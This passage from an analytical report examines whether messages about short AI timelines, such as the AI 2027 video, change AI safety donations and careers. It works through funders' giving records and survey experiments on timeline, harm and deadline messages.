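Another critic complained that the AI 2027 video implied broad expert agreement with the scenario. The survey by Grace and colleagues supports this complaint, since AI researchers' combined forecast in 2023 was 2047. A viewer who acted on the video may have misunderstood what most researchers then believed.

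Alarm can also discourage action. One viewer liked the video but felt dread afterward and thought there was nothing he could do. He worried that younger viewers would feel this more strongly, because many current students would not graduate until after 2027. Another viewer had avoided *AI 2027* to protect their mental health, but found the presenter's manner made the dark material bearable.

Another objection concerned the jobs the video led viewers to. In the week after its release, one critic followed its links to the charity's job board and found that three of the top five listings were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all trying to build AGI. The charity's staff replied that they don't list jobs at these companies that advance AI capabilities, and that they try to include only jobs that can contribute to safety. The critic argued that safety work inside such companies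 has often helped them release products. Anyone counting career changes after the video would have to decide whether a viewer who took one of those jobs had gone into AI safety.

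## AI safety donations and donors' stated reasons

Donations to AI safety have grown much faster over the past two years than applications to MATS. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the field's largest grant programme puts its AI commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, expects more than $1 billion in 2026, and gives shorter timelines as one reason for the increase.

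If short-timeline messages have moved a lot of money, these totals should include the effect, but other factors also affect them. A handful of people decide where most of the money goes, and their wealth depends heavily on technology share and cryptocurrency prices. FTX, whose founder had become a major donor, also went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

### What the main funders gave

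Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants in about a dozen causes, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collected money from the public and larger funders and gave small grants, many to individuals, until its managers announced its closure in August 2026.

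| Year | Coefficient Giving, AI safety | SFF | Tallinn, all causes | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $5.7M, all causes | – | – |
| 2021 | – | $19.6M, all causes | $22M | – |
| 2022 | – | $22.4M, all causes | $23M | About $12M, all causes |
| 2023 | $46M | About $30M for AI | $44M | About $4.3M for AI |
| 2024 | $63.6M from public records, $168M by its own count | $13.2M for AI | $51M | About $4M for AI |
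| 2025 | $351M by its own count | About $29.5M recommended for AI | – | – |
| 2026 | Over $1B expected | $20M to $40M planned, all causes | – | Closing |

The AI figures for 2023, and those from public records for 2024, come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a count based mainly on funders' grant databases. SFF's totals for 2020 to 2022 are less certain and come from Longterm Wiki, which collects figures from other sites. Most of SFF's money comes from Tallinn, so adding the SFF and Tallinn columns would count that money twice.

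EA Funds (2023), which runs the LTFF, reported paying out $12 million in 2022. That figure may be a little high, because Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the fund's payments at $12.16 million for the sixteen months from January 2022 through April 2023.

The table's figures for Coefficient's giving, $46 million in 2023 and $168 million in 2024, measure different things. The first comes from public records, which show an increase of 38% to $63.6 million in 2024. The second is Coefficient's own count, which also includes security work and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for technical safety research alone in 2024, which happens to equal the public-records count for all its AI safety grants in 2023.

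The public records are also getting less complete. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* warns that its grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024.

SFF's AI grants dropped by more than half in 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean Tallinn lost interest in AI safety, since his total giving rose from $44 million to $51 million. That total is also an imperfect measure of his interest, because some of it goes to other causes, such as feeding people after disasters.

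Giving to AI safety was rising long before ChatGPT. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) says that by February 2017 the field had been growing quickly for three years, since the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. The *Overview* quotes estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. The two estimates use different methods, but even a much smaller increase would be a substantial pre-trend.

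### Promises and payments

Annual donation totals can combine pledges, grants and completed transfers. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, some of which cover several years. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If all of that money is counted in 2026, commitments could fall sharply in 2027 without either organisation having to cut its budget.

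The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. At the time, SFF had paid out $6.15 million of this, and about $18.5 million was awaiting payment. The remaining $9.7 million would be paid only if the recipients raised enough money from other donors. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* estimates AI's share at 86%, classifying the 89 recipients mostly from their websites.

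*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) explains the matching condition as an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". A funder can therefore promise more because applicants want more money, even if no forecast or new model has changed the funder's mind.

### FTX, share prices and ether

FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022. The *Overview* estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by that August. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and many recipients had to return money received after 11 August.

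The collapse took money out of AI safety just as ChatGPT was making more people interested in it. Total donations could therefore have stayed flat in 2023 even if AI news or messages greatly increased giving.

FTX's collapse also gave other donors a reason to give more. Open Philanthropy helped some organisations that had lost Future Fund money, and wrote in its review of 2023 that better projects became available to it once the Future Fund was gone. A donor who gave $1 million to a group that had just lost $1 million in FTX funding would record an increase in giving, but the group would have no more money than before.

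Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell, by about half during 2022, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and by early 2024 had recovered about half of the loss. The decline affected its giving to causes unrelated to AI as well. Open Philanthropy's *Update on our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommended* (2022) announced an increase of $50 million for global health charities instead of the $200 million projected the previous autumn. A fall in assets can reduce planned giving to a cause even if the funder's view of that cause hasn't changed.

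In 2023, when GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement came out, Open Philanthropy hired more staff to work on catastrophic risks but didn't increase its grants in that area much. It planned to roughly double those grants over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. It estimated that the number of such projects had been growing by about 50% a year, because more people were working in the field. Short-timeline messages could have contributed to that growth by bringing in new researchers. Donations would then rise because there was more to fund, even if no message had persuaded a donor.

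Bergal and colleagues reported that applications to the LTFF rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. But less money was available, so the fund raised its standards at the end of 2022. By the new standards, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought the new prominence of AI risk might relieve the shortage.

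*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The minimum almost tripled, from $14.4 million in 2021 to $42 million in 2024, because ether's lowest price rose, regardless of anything he read about AI.

Tallinn gave more than the minimum in every year from 2021 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reported $23 million in grants against a minimum of $19.9 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024) reported $44 million against a minimum of $23.8 million. His giving therefore nearly doubled in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, while the minimum rose by only a fifth. In 2024 the minimum rose 76%, but his giving rose only 16%.

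The formula can't explain the 2023 increase, which could have come from AI news, that spring's open letters or the funding gap left by FTX. Part of the increase may also reflect when donations were reported, since *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) mentions a substantial project that he left out of the 2021 figures and might report later.

### Money from the AI boom

AI progress can increase donations just by making potential donors richer. For example, an engineer who joined an AI company in 2021 might have decided then to give half of her shares to AI safety. If the shares are worth twenty times as much when she sells them, her gift will be twenty times as large, even though her AI timeline and her generosity haven't changed.

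Several funders are preparing for gifts like hers. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes other funders' interest in distributing billions of dollars from AI company employees. EA Funds has started a replacement for the LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund, which it describes as a bet that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". Coefficient also expects new donors but is unsure how much they will give and when.

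The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is already giving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of the field's funders, estimates that the foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $250 million in 2026. That increase would noticeably raise total donations, but it would result from OpenAI's value and the foundation's creation, regardless of what anyone had said about when AGI might arrive.

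### A few decisions

The bulletin's estimates also show how concentrated the money is.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| SFF | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and BlueDot Impact together | $16M | $50M |
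| Total of these rows | $541M | $1,780M |

Many of these numbers are rough. The figure for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, is double its apparent giving in the first half of the year, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Still, Coefficient supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 total. The four largest funders in the 2026 column account for about 98% of the expected increase.

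So few people make the funding decisions that the trend in total donations is very weak evidence of how donors in general respond to messages. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is almost as large as everything Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024. If the four largest funders tripled their giving after reading the same forecast, the total would rise sharply, but the evidence would still come from four organisations whose staff know each other and read the same things.

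An event study of Coefficient Giving's commitments could easily mislead, because the speed of its grant approvals also affects when it commits money. In March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. Coefficient also sped up its grantmaking that spring, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In August, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Faster approvals may explain the timing of that total better than any forecast or model release in July.

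Small donors are numerous enough to study statistically, but they add little to the total donated. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to a fund for risks from AI and other emerging technologies, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity, recorded $22.7 million in gifts in 2021. About a tenth went to longtermist charities, and the *Overview* guesses from this that members give about $1 million a year to AI safety.

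Even if small donors gave $5 million in 2025, doubling that would have added less than 1% to the field's funding. A message could therefore greatly increase small donors' giving without noticeably changing the total. Detecting its effect would require records of individual gifts or an experiment that measures them.

Large donors also pay for some of the messages. The Center for AI Safety was already receiving money from Open Philanthropy when it published the extinction statement. SFF recommended about $2 million in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, and a commenter thanked Tallinn for helping to start the scenario. If donations and alarming forecasts rise together, part of the reason may be that donors who were already worried funded people who write forecasts.

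### Donors who mention timelines

Around September 2026, Coefficient made the clearest statement linking timelines to donations. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner, potentially within a few years. The grantmaking head's own timelines had also shortened, mainly because of better models, coding agents, AI companies' rapid revenue growth and daily experience using AI.

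Shorter timelines are a stated reason for giving here, but the author attributes them largely to AI progress and doesn't credit any particular message. The author also thinks most of Coefficient's AI work would be worth doing even if timelines were long. Spending on the work of a team led by Claire Zabel, which plans what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, is more likely to depend on short timelines.

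Berger writes in the CEO's letter that he had spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and American policy, and at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI risk was as important or tractable as they thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down. By March 2026 he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he had been, and he cited recent models and METR's measurements of what they could do.

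He had worked for a decade alongside people who took advanced AI very seriously, so he had probably already heard the argument. Watching the predictions come true seems to have persuaded him. The forecasts probably still mattered, because they gave him something to compare the new models with. Someone who had never seen a short-timeline forecast could be just as impressed by a new model and draw no conclusion about the next five years.

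Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2016, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He reasoned that a modest probability of an enormous change justified early investment, especially when few other philanthropists were interested. By that reasoning, a shorter timeline strengthens the case for funding but wasn't needed to justify starting.

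These statements come from advisers who don't own the money. Open Philanthropy stressed in its review of 2023 that it recommends grants and doesn't ultimately control what Tuna and Moskovitz do with their fortune. The 2026 post is also a recruitment appeal. In it, Coefficient warns that transformative AI may be close, then invites readers to apply for jobs and to found new organisations with its help. An organisation short of staff has good reason to emphasise urgency, although this one is also spending the money.

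Coefficient's biosecurity programme is a rough comparison for AI giving, as biosecurity was in the Effective Altruism Survey. Its grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by around September 2026. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was a factor of 2.2, compared with 2.1 for AI commitments. This similar growth is some evidence that timelines were not the main reason AI giving grew.

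Some of the growth in biosecurity may be a response to AI, since Open Philanthropy noted in early 2025 that leading models were close to being able to help design biological weapons. But Coefficient is also greatly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, wants to give faster, and Coefficient is attracting new donors. Those two changes would have raised AI giving somewhat even if everyone's timelines had stayed the same.

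### Tractability, neglect and trust

Better AI can also make donations to safety research more effective. Coefficient made more than 200 grants for technical safety research in 2025, worth $157 million, over three times its 2024 total. According to Berger, staff saw in early 2025 that more capable models had made safety experiments more practical, and that a lack of money and talent was now holding the field back more than a lack of good research ideas. This is an effect of AI progress on donations, and it would be a reason to give more even for a donor who expected AGI in 2060.

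Some funders said their decisions about AI safety depended partly on how much others were giving. Open Philanthropy cited other philanthropists' neglect of the field as a reason for entering it, and the gap left by FTX as a reason for doing more. Few others were giving to AI safety when the LTFF, a small funder, started in 2017. By August 2026, other funders ran large programmes covering much of what it had supported, which its managers gave as one reason for closing it. They also mentioned the pace of AI progress, their wish to do other work, and the legal complications of their more unusual grants.

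According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totalling just under $35 million. Its managers believed that donors had given because they trusted particular people's judgement, so they closed the fund instead of handing its name to a new team. If they are right about their donors, a gift to the LTFF is poor evidence that the donor had a view on timelines, because the donor may have left that question to the managers.

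In 2024, a commenter asked Tallinn about the value of promoting rationality. Tallinn replied that the top priority should be to slow down "the extinction race" quickly, so that there would be time for slower projects. He evidently thought time was short, but he did not name a year, and his reply explains what he wanted to fund more than how much he wanted to give.

### Giving sooner and giving more

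Suppose a donor has $10 million and plans to give $1 million a year to AI safety for ten years. She then comes to expect AGI in five years and starts giving $2 million a year. Her annual donations double, but she still gives $10 million in total. For the first five years, her donation records look the same as those of a donor who has decided to give twice as much in total.

Some of the recent growth in AI safety donations is probably money that donors would otherwise have given later. Tuna and Moskovitz have long intended to spend their money within their lifetimes, so an increase this year may come partly out of what they would have given in the 2030s. It is harder to tell whether they have also moved money to AI safety from other causes, particularly while their giving to those causes is growing.

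Coefficient Giving argues for giving early because organisations need time to hire, plan and expand, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. It adds that a larger field will be better prepared when new donors arrive. This second reason would hold even with long AI timelines, as long as the new money was coming soon.

Tallinn was much less sure what a short timeline implies. When asked in April 2025 whether he had a plan for his remaining giving in light of his timelines, he said that he had none and that his timelines were quite uncertain. Even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". His record alone makes him look like someone hurrying to give, since he more than doubled his giving between 2022 and 2024 and had helped fund *AI 2027*.

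The disagreement is mainly about whether there are enough good projects. A short timeline is a strong reason to give now if a donor can find excellent researchers who are waiting for money. But if the best researchers already have funding and too few people can run new organisations, spending faster may mostly fund worse projects. Coefficient sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and says a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its impact.

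Short timelines can even lead a donor to delay giving. Someone who owns shares in an AI company and expects rapid progress may expect the shares to be worth far more next year. Waiting could allow a larger gift, though organisations would have less time to use it. In donation records, it would look as if the message had discouraged this donor from giving.

Other people may believe a forecast of short timelines and spend their money elsewhere, on global health charities or, like Sharon Korinek in the Marketplace report, on an expensive holiday. Records of AI safety donations leave these people out, so the records can't show how often believing such a forecast leads people to give nothing to AI safety.

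### An urgent appeal in 2023

In August 2023, EA Funds asked the public for about $2.7 million for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) over six months. It also asked for about $1.7 million for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement's own projects. Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every dollar donated, up to $3.5 million per fund.

The appeal gave three reasons to donate immediately: the funding shortage was unexpectedly large, good projects were going unfunded, and steadier income would give the funds time to find large donors. None of these reasons was about when AGI might arrive. EA Funds blamed the shortage mainly on FTX and partly on the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrency. Habryka argued that a donation in August would do substantially more good than one in December, because larger funders would probably have stepped in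 by December.

| | LTFF | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Target from the public, six months | $2.7M | $1.7M |
| Expected without a campaign, six months | $720,000 | $400,000 |
| Received or firmly promised by 13 September | About $1.1M | About $500,000 |
| Donations implied by the match on 21 December | At least $1.75M | About $650,000 |

The last row follows from the matching terms. By 21 December, EA Funds reported that the LTFF had used its full $3.5 million match, which required $1.75 million in donations. The other fund had used $1.3 million of its match. With about six weeks left before the matching deadline, neither fund had clearly reached its target, but both had already raised more than EA Funds expected for the whole six months. A fund manager later reported on Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page that the LTFF had paid out the matching funds, so at least some of the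 promised money became grants.

An appeal that doesn't mention a date for AGI can therefore bring in well over a million dollars for a fund that mostly supports AI safety. It is unclear how much of that was due to the appeal's urgency, because the offer to triple every gift was a powerful incentive in itself. The appeal also came in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when potential donors were hearing about AI from many other sources.

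Comparing the two funds removes some of these complications, because they had the same organiser and matching offer and raised money over the same few months. The LTFF raised at least 2.4 times what EA Funds had expected without a campaign, and the EA Infrastructure Fund raised about 1.6 times. New interest in AI could explain the difference, but so could reluctance among some donors in 2023 to fund effective altruism's own projects, since FTX's founder had been one of the movement's best-known supporters.

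## Randomised experiments on timeline messages

If researchers choose at random who reads a message, readers and non-readers will on average have seen the same AI news, used the same products and held the same opinions beforehand. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the message.

Several survey experiments allow this comparison, unlike the records from fellowships, funders and 80,000 Hours, but most of them vary something other than the date. A study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closest to a direct test.

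### The same job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, randomly assigning each to a control group that got no timeline or to one of three short texts about AI and jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, summarises the texts without reprinting them. In each one, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One text gave 2026 as the year this AI would arrive, another 2030 and the third 2060. Apparently, none of the texts contained a request.

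Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the readers of all three texts and compared them with the control group, the readers were more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy preferences were no different.

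Comparing readers of the 2026 text with readers of the 2060 text isolates the effect of the date. The effect of the texts as a whole, including the experts and the list of threatened professions, is measured by comparing all the readers with the control group. The texts seem to have worried people somewhat, but moving the date 34 years closer didn't noticeably add to the worry.

That is surprising, because the date should matter a lot for job loss. A 35-year-old who read the 2060 text would be 71 by then, so most adults in that group could expect to retire before the losses happened. Perhaps they were worried about society in general, or reacted to the list of professions and paid little attention to the year.

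The abstract and the press release give no effect sizes or intervals, but the sample size allows a rough estimate of what the study could have missed. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each. If about half the people in each of two groups were worried about job loss, the margin of error on the difference between them would be between five and six percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a rise in worry of two or three points from a near date, but it would probably have detected a rise of ten points.

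The UC Merced press release is less consistent than the abstract. Its title suggests that people don't worry even when told that AI could soon take their jobs, although the texts did raise concern when their results were pooled. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, which the abstract contradicts, but later says that only the 2060 text significantly raised this worry.

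Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away. That is possible, but the result doesn't show that the 2060 text worked better than the others. If the 2060 text had raised worry by six points and the 2030 text by five, only the first increase might have been statistically significant.

Credibility also matters because the texts apparently had little effect on when people expected job losses to occur, though readers may have brought their estimates forward somewhat. A person who reads that AI will arrive in 2026 and still expects it in 2045 has not adopted a short timeline. Her answers show that one short text is a poor way to change a forecast, but they are very weak evidence of what she would do if she believed it. *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland thought that spending time around people with shorter timelines had helped shorten his own, but that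 is much more exposure than any survey can provide.

### From the public to likely recruits

AI safety organisations don't need to persuade the average American. If a message led one US adult in a thousand to apply for an AI safety fellowship, there would be about a quarter of a million applicants, more than a hundred times as many as MATS had for Summer 2026. A survey group of 610 people would probably include at most one such person, and its average answers would look the same as before.

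The study's focus on job loss also limits what it can show about AI safety. People who expect to lose their jobs might retrain, save money or vote differently, and none of those would appear in an AI safety charity's records. People have fewer ways to protect themselves individually against human extinction, so the date might matter more in a message about that. Menon and Zhang's results can't show whether it does.

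In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) This sample was closer to the people AI safety organisations want to recruit. Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essays on the prospect of AGI by 2027. Two others were a piece on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an older warning by Bill Joy about other technologies. The fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

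Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. At the start, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Opinions moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the Aschenbrenner excerpt and the WIRED article drew similar responses.

This is weak evidence that near dates don't work on experts. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, so only very large differences between the groups would have stood out. The readings also differed in author, style and subject as well as in the predicted date for powerful AI. In two of the comments that Field published, experts object to forecasting by extending a trend, which is how Aschenbrenner arrives at his date. Giving a technical audience a specific year may therefore start an argument about the method behind it.

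People who already follow the subject may respond less to messages about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard and found that the more familiar people already were with the topic, the less their estimates of the risk rose (correlation −0.38). If timelines work the same way, a donor who has read about them for years will hardly react to one more email. But the more familiar audience members may have arrived with higher estimates, which would have left less room for an increase.

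Field didn't ask whether anyone was considering a move into AI safety. No known experiment has randomised AI timelines and then measured career intentions.

### Messages that vary the harm

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which dangers to mention but did not vary the timeline. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

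Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. They came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

The method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so a theme's rank doesn't show whether its messages are persuasive. The study had no control group that saw no message, and participants had no chance to sign or donate anything. They predicted what would move them, and those predictions can be wrong. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action.

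Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message about AI as a therapist sharply lowered the mental health theme's average score, which was about zero without it. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better or worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction did badly because it seems abstract and distant. Menon and Zhang found that a nearer date didn't make even a familiar danger like job loss more worrying, which suggests that a near date wouldn't help by making extinction feel closer. Trippenbach and colleagues are also doubtful about *AI 2027*, arguing that most people underestimate exponential growth and so find a scenario built on it unrealistic. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

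They also note that people in AI safety are unusual in that warnings of mortal danger moved many of them to act. An organisation that wants a million signatures on a petition should probably take the ranking seriously, but a fellowship looking for 120 researchers has less reason to care which message the average American prefers.

### The 79% who became more concerned

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a much more encouraging result. He asked 100 people in the United States to read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Participants spent an average of three minutes reading the text and answering the questions.

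Wilson assigned the texts at random but had no control group, because everyone read something about AI risk. The experiment can therefore compare the four texts with each other, but it can't show the effect of any of them compared with reading nothing. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the texts could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The 79% comes from asking people whether the reading had affected their concern. Three of the five possible answers were increases (slightly, moderately or much more concerned), and the other two were no change and less concerned. The purpose of the survey must have been fairly obvious, and 20 of the 100 respondents were Wilson's friends and family. Some people probably did become more worried, but others may have meant only that the text was worrying, or given the answer they thought he wanted.

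Wilson treats it as definitive that short readings can change people's concern. Field's experiment suggests more caution. He asked for opinions before and after the reading and included an ordinary article about AI as a baseline, and with those additions the effect of the alarming texts was hard to see. The participants were very different, though, and machine learning researchers may be harder to persuade than the public.

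The Harvard survey asked people for their views both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. A talk and discussion may well be more persuasive than a three-minute text. But the survey had no similar comparison group that heard a different talk, and its respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. None of Wilson's four texts was mainly about when AI would arrive, so even a properly controlled version would have tested messages about AI's danger more than messages about its timing.

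### Concern without donations

A message that makes people more concerned may not lead them to give money, as research on climate change shows. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,654 American parents with a child aged 15 or under. Some read a factual report describing two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Others read the same content as an AI-written letter from a person living in 2050, or from their own child in that year.

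At the end, participants received a 50-cent bonus that they could keep or give to a tree-planting charity. Both kinds of letter raised empathic concern for future generations more than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy.

| Outcome, compared with the factual report | Letter from a future person | Letter from own future child |
|---|---|---|
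| Share donating the bonus | +3 points (95% interval −2 to +9) | +4 points (−2 to +10) |
| Support for the climate policies | −0.01 (−0.20 to +0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to +0.14) |

The study shows that concern can rise clearly while any effect on giving is too small to detect. The intervals include a modest increase in donations, so the study doesn't rule out an effect. The control group also read about the climate, so the study compares two styles of climate message.

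The sample probably makes the letters look more effective than they were. Powdthavee and colleagues had planned to include only people who read both versions of 2050, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups began at about the same size, more people gave up on the letters than on the report. Those who kept reading the letters may have already cared more about the climate, which would have inflated both concern and donations in the letter groups.

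The letters also made good climate outcomes seem less likely. The viewer of the *AI 2027* video who felt dread and thought he could do nothing may have reacted similarly. A message can make people care more about a problem but feel less hopeful about solving it, and the two effects could cancel out when people decide whether to donate.

A message can change what people say they want without making them more likely to act, even when the action is free. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly showed some of them a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on the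 share willing to sign a Change.org petition, and the other two statements lowered that share by about three points.

Overall, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition. Only about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Part of the drop may be because the link to the petition didn't appear until the end of the survey. Signatures couldn't be matched to the statements people had read, so the effects above are on stated willingness.

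Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 people again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. If the effect of a timeline message fades as quickly, the message would have to prompt a donation or an application within weeks, or people would have to hear it repeatedly. A single article is unlikely to keep influencing many people for the roughly two years that 80,000 Hours' users take to change careers. People who read about AI every week are reminded often, but their choices then can't be attributed to any single message.

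Messages can still change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive AI about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people in the control group. The experiment used 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and those that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that produced the most signatures.

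The same approach can raise money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. An AI raised the share they gave by 14.7 percentage points more than human canvassers did (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). These conversations included a direct request for money, and they had advantages over a short timeline message because the persuader could answer each person's objections and the person could act immediately.

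If attitudes and actions can change independently, the lack of extra concern in Menon and Zhang's study doesn't prove that near dates have no effect on donations. A donor who is already as worried as she can be might still give this month instead of next year because of the date. A message that increases concern may also raise no money. Only an experiment that records gifts or applications can show whether near dates affect them, and none of the experiments on AI timelines recorded either.

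### Deadlines in charity appeals

Real gifts are hard to measure because most people who read an appeal don't respond. *An effective altruist message test* put three short messages about effective giving into a survey of 1,200 Americans. One said that $3,500 could save a life, one made a moral argument for giving, and one presented giving as an opportunity. None noticeably raised the share of people who planned to donate at least 6% of their income.

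The survey also offered links for donating to a malaria charity or joining Giving What We Can. Only ten people clicked on either, too few to compare the messages. At that rate, a study would need nearly 3,000 people in each of the message and control groups to have a good chance of clearly detecting a doubling in clicks, and Menon and Zhang's whole sample was smaller than that.

Some charities with large mailing lists have used such tests to study urgency. In *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, Damgaard and Gravert (2017) sent emails and text messages to about 53,000 past donors to a large Danish charity. According to Aarhus BSS's *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, an anonymous contributor would add 10 kroner (about $1.50) to any donation made before a deadline. The email deadlines were three days away, ten days away or the first of the next month,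 and the shortest text message deadline was midnight the following day.

The length of the deadline made no difference to how many people gave. Nearly all donations came in the first two or three days, even when people had weeks left, which Damgaard and Gravert call a "now-or-never" effect. According to Aarhus BSS, people with longer deadlines gave larger amounts. Damgaard thinks people dislike pressure and respond to a short deadline by agreeing to give quickly but giving less.

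A short deadline can still get a higher response than a longer one. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) invited people to complete an online survey that would earn a donation for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The response was highest with no deadline and lowest with a month. The researchers suggest that people given a month feel free to put the task off, and that some then forget. Participants were giving their time rather than their money, so the result may not hold for donations.

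These experiments are the closest available evidence on whether urgency itself makes people give, and they offer little support for the idea that a tighter deadline brings in more donors. However, a forecast of AGI by 2030 is an unusual deadline because it is uncertain and years away, so a donor who reads it in 2026 can wait several months and still expect to be in time. The forecast also gives her a reason to think the problem is more serious than she had assumed. The Danish deadlines applied only to an extra 10 kroner and gave nobody a new reason to care about the cause.

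## Why messages and capability news are hard to separate

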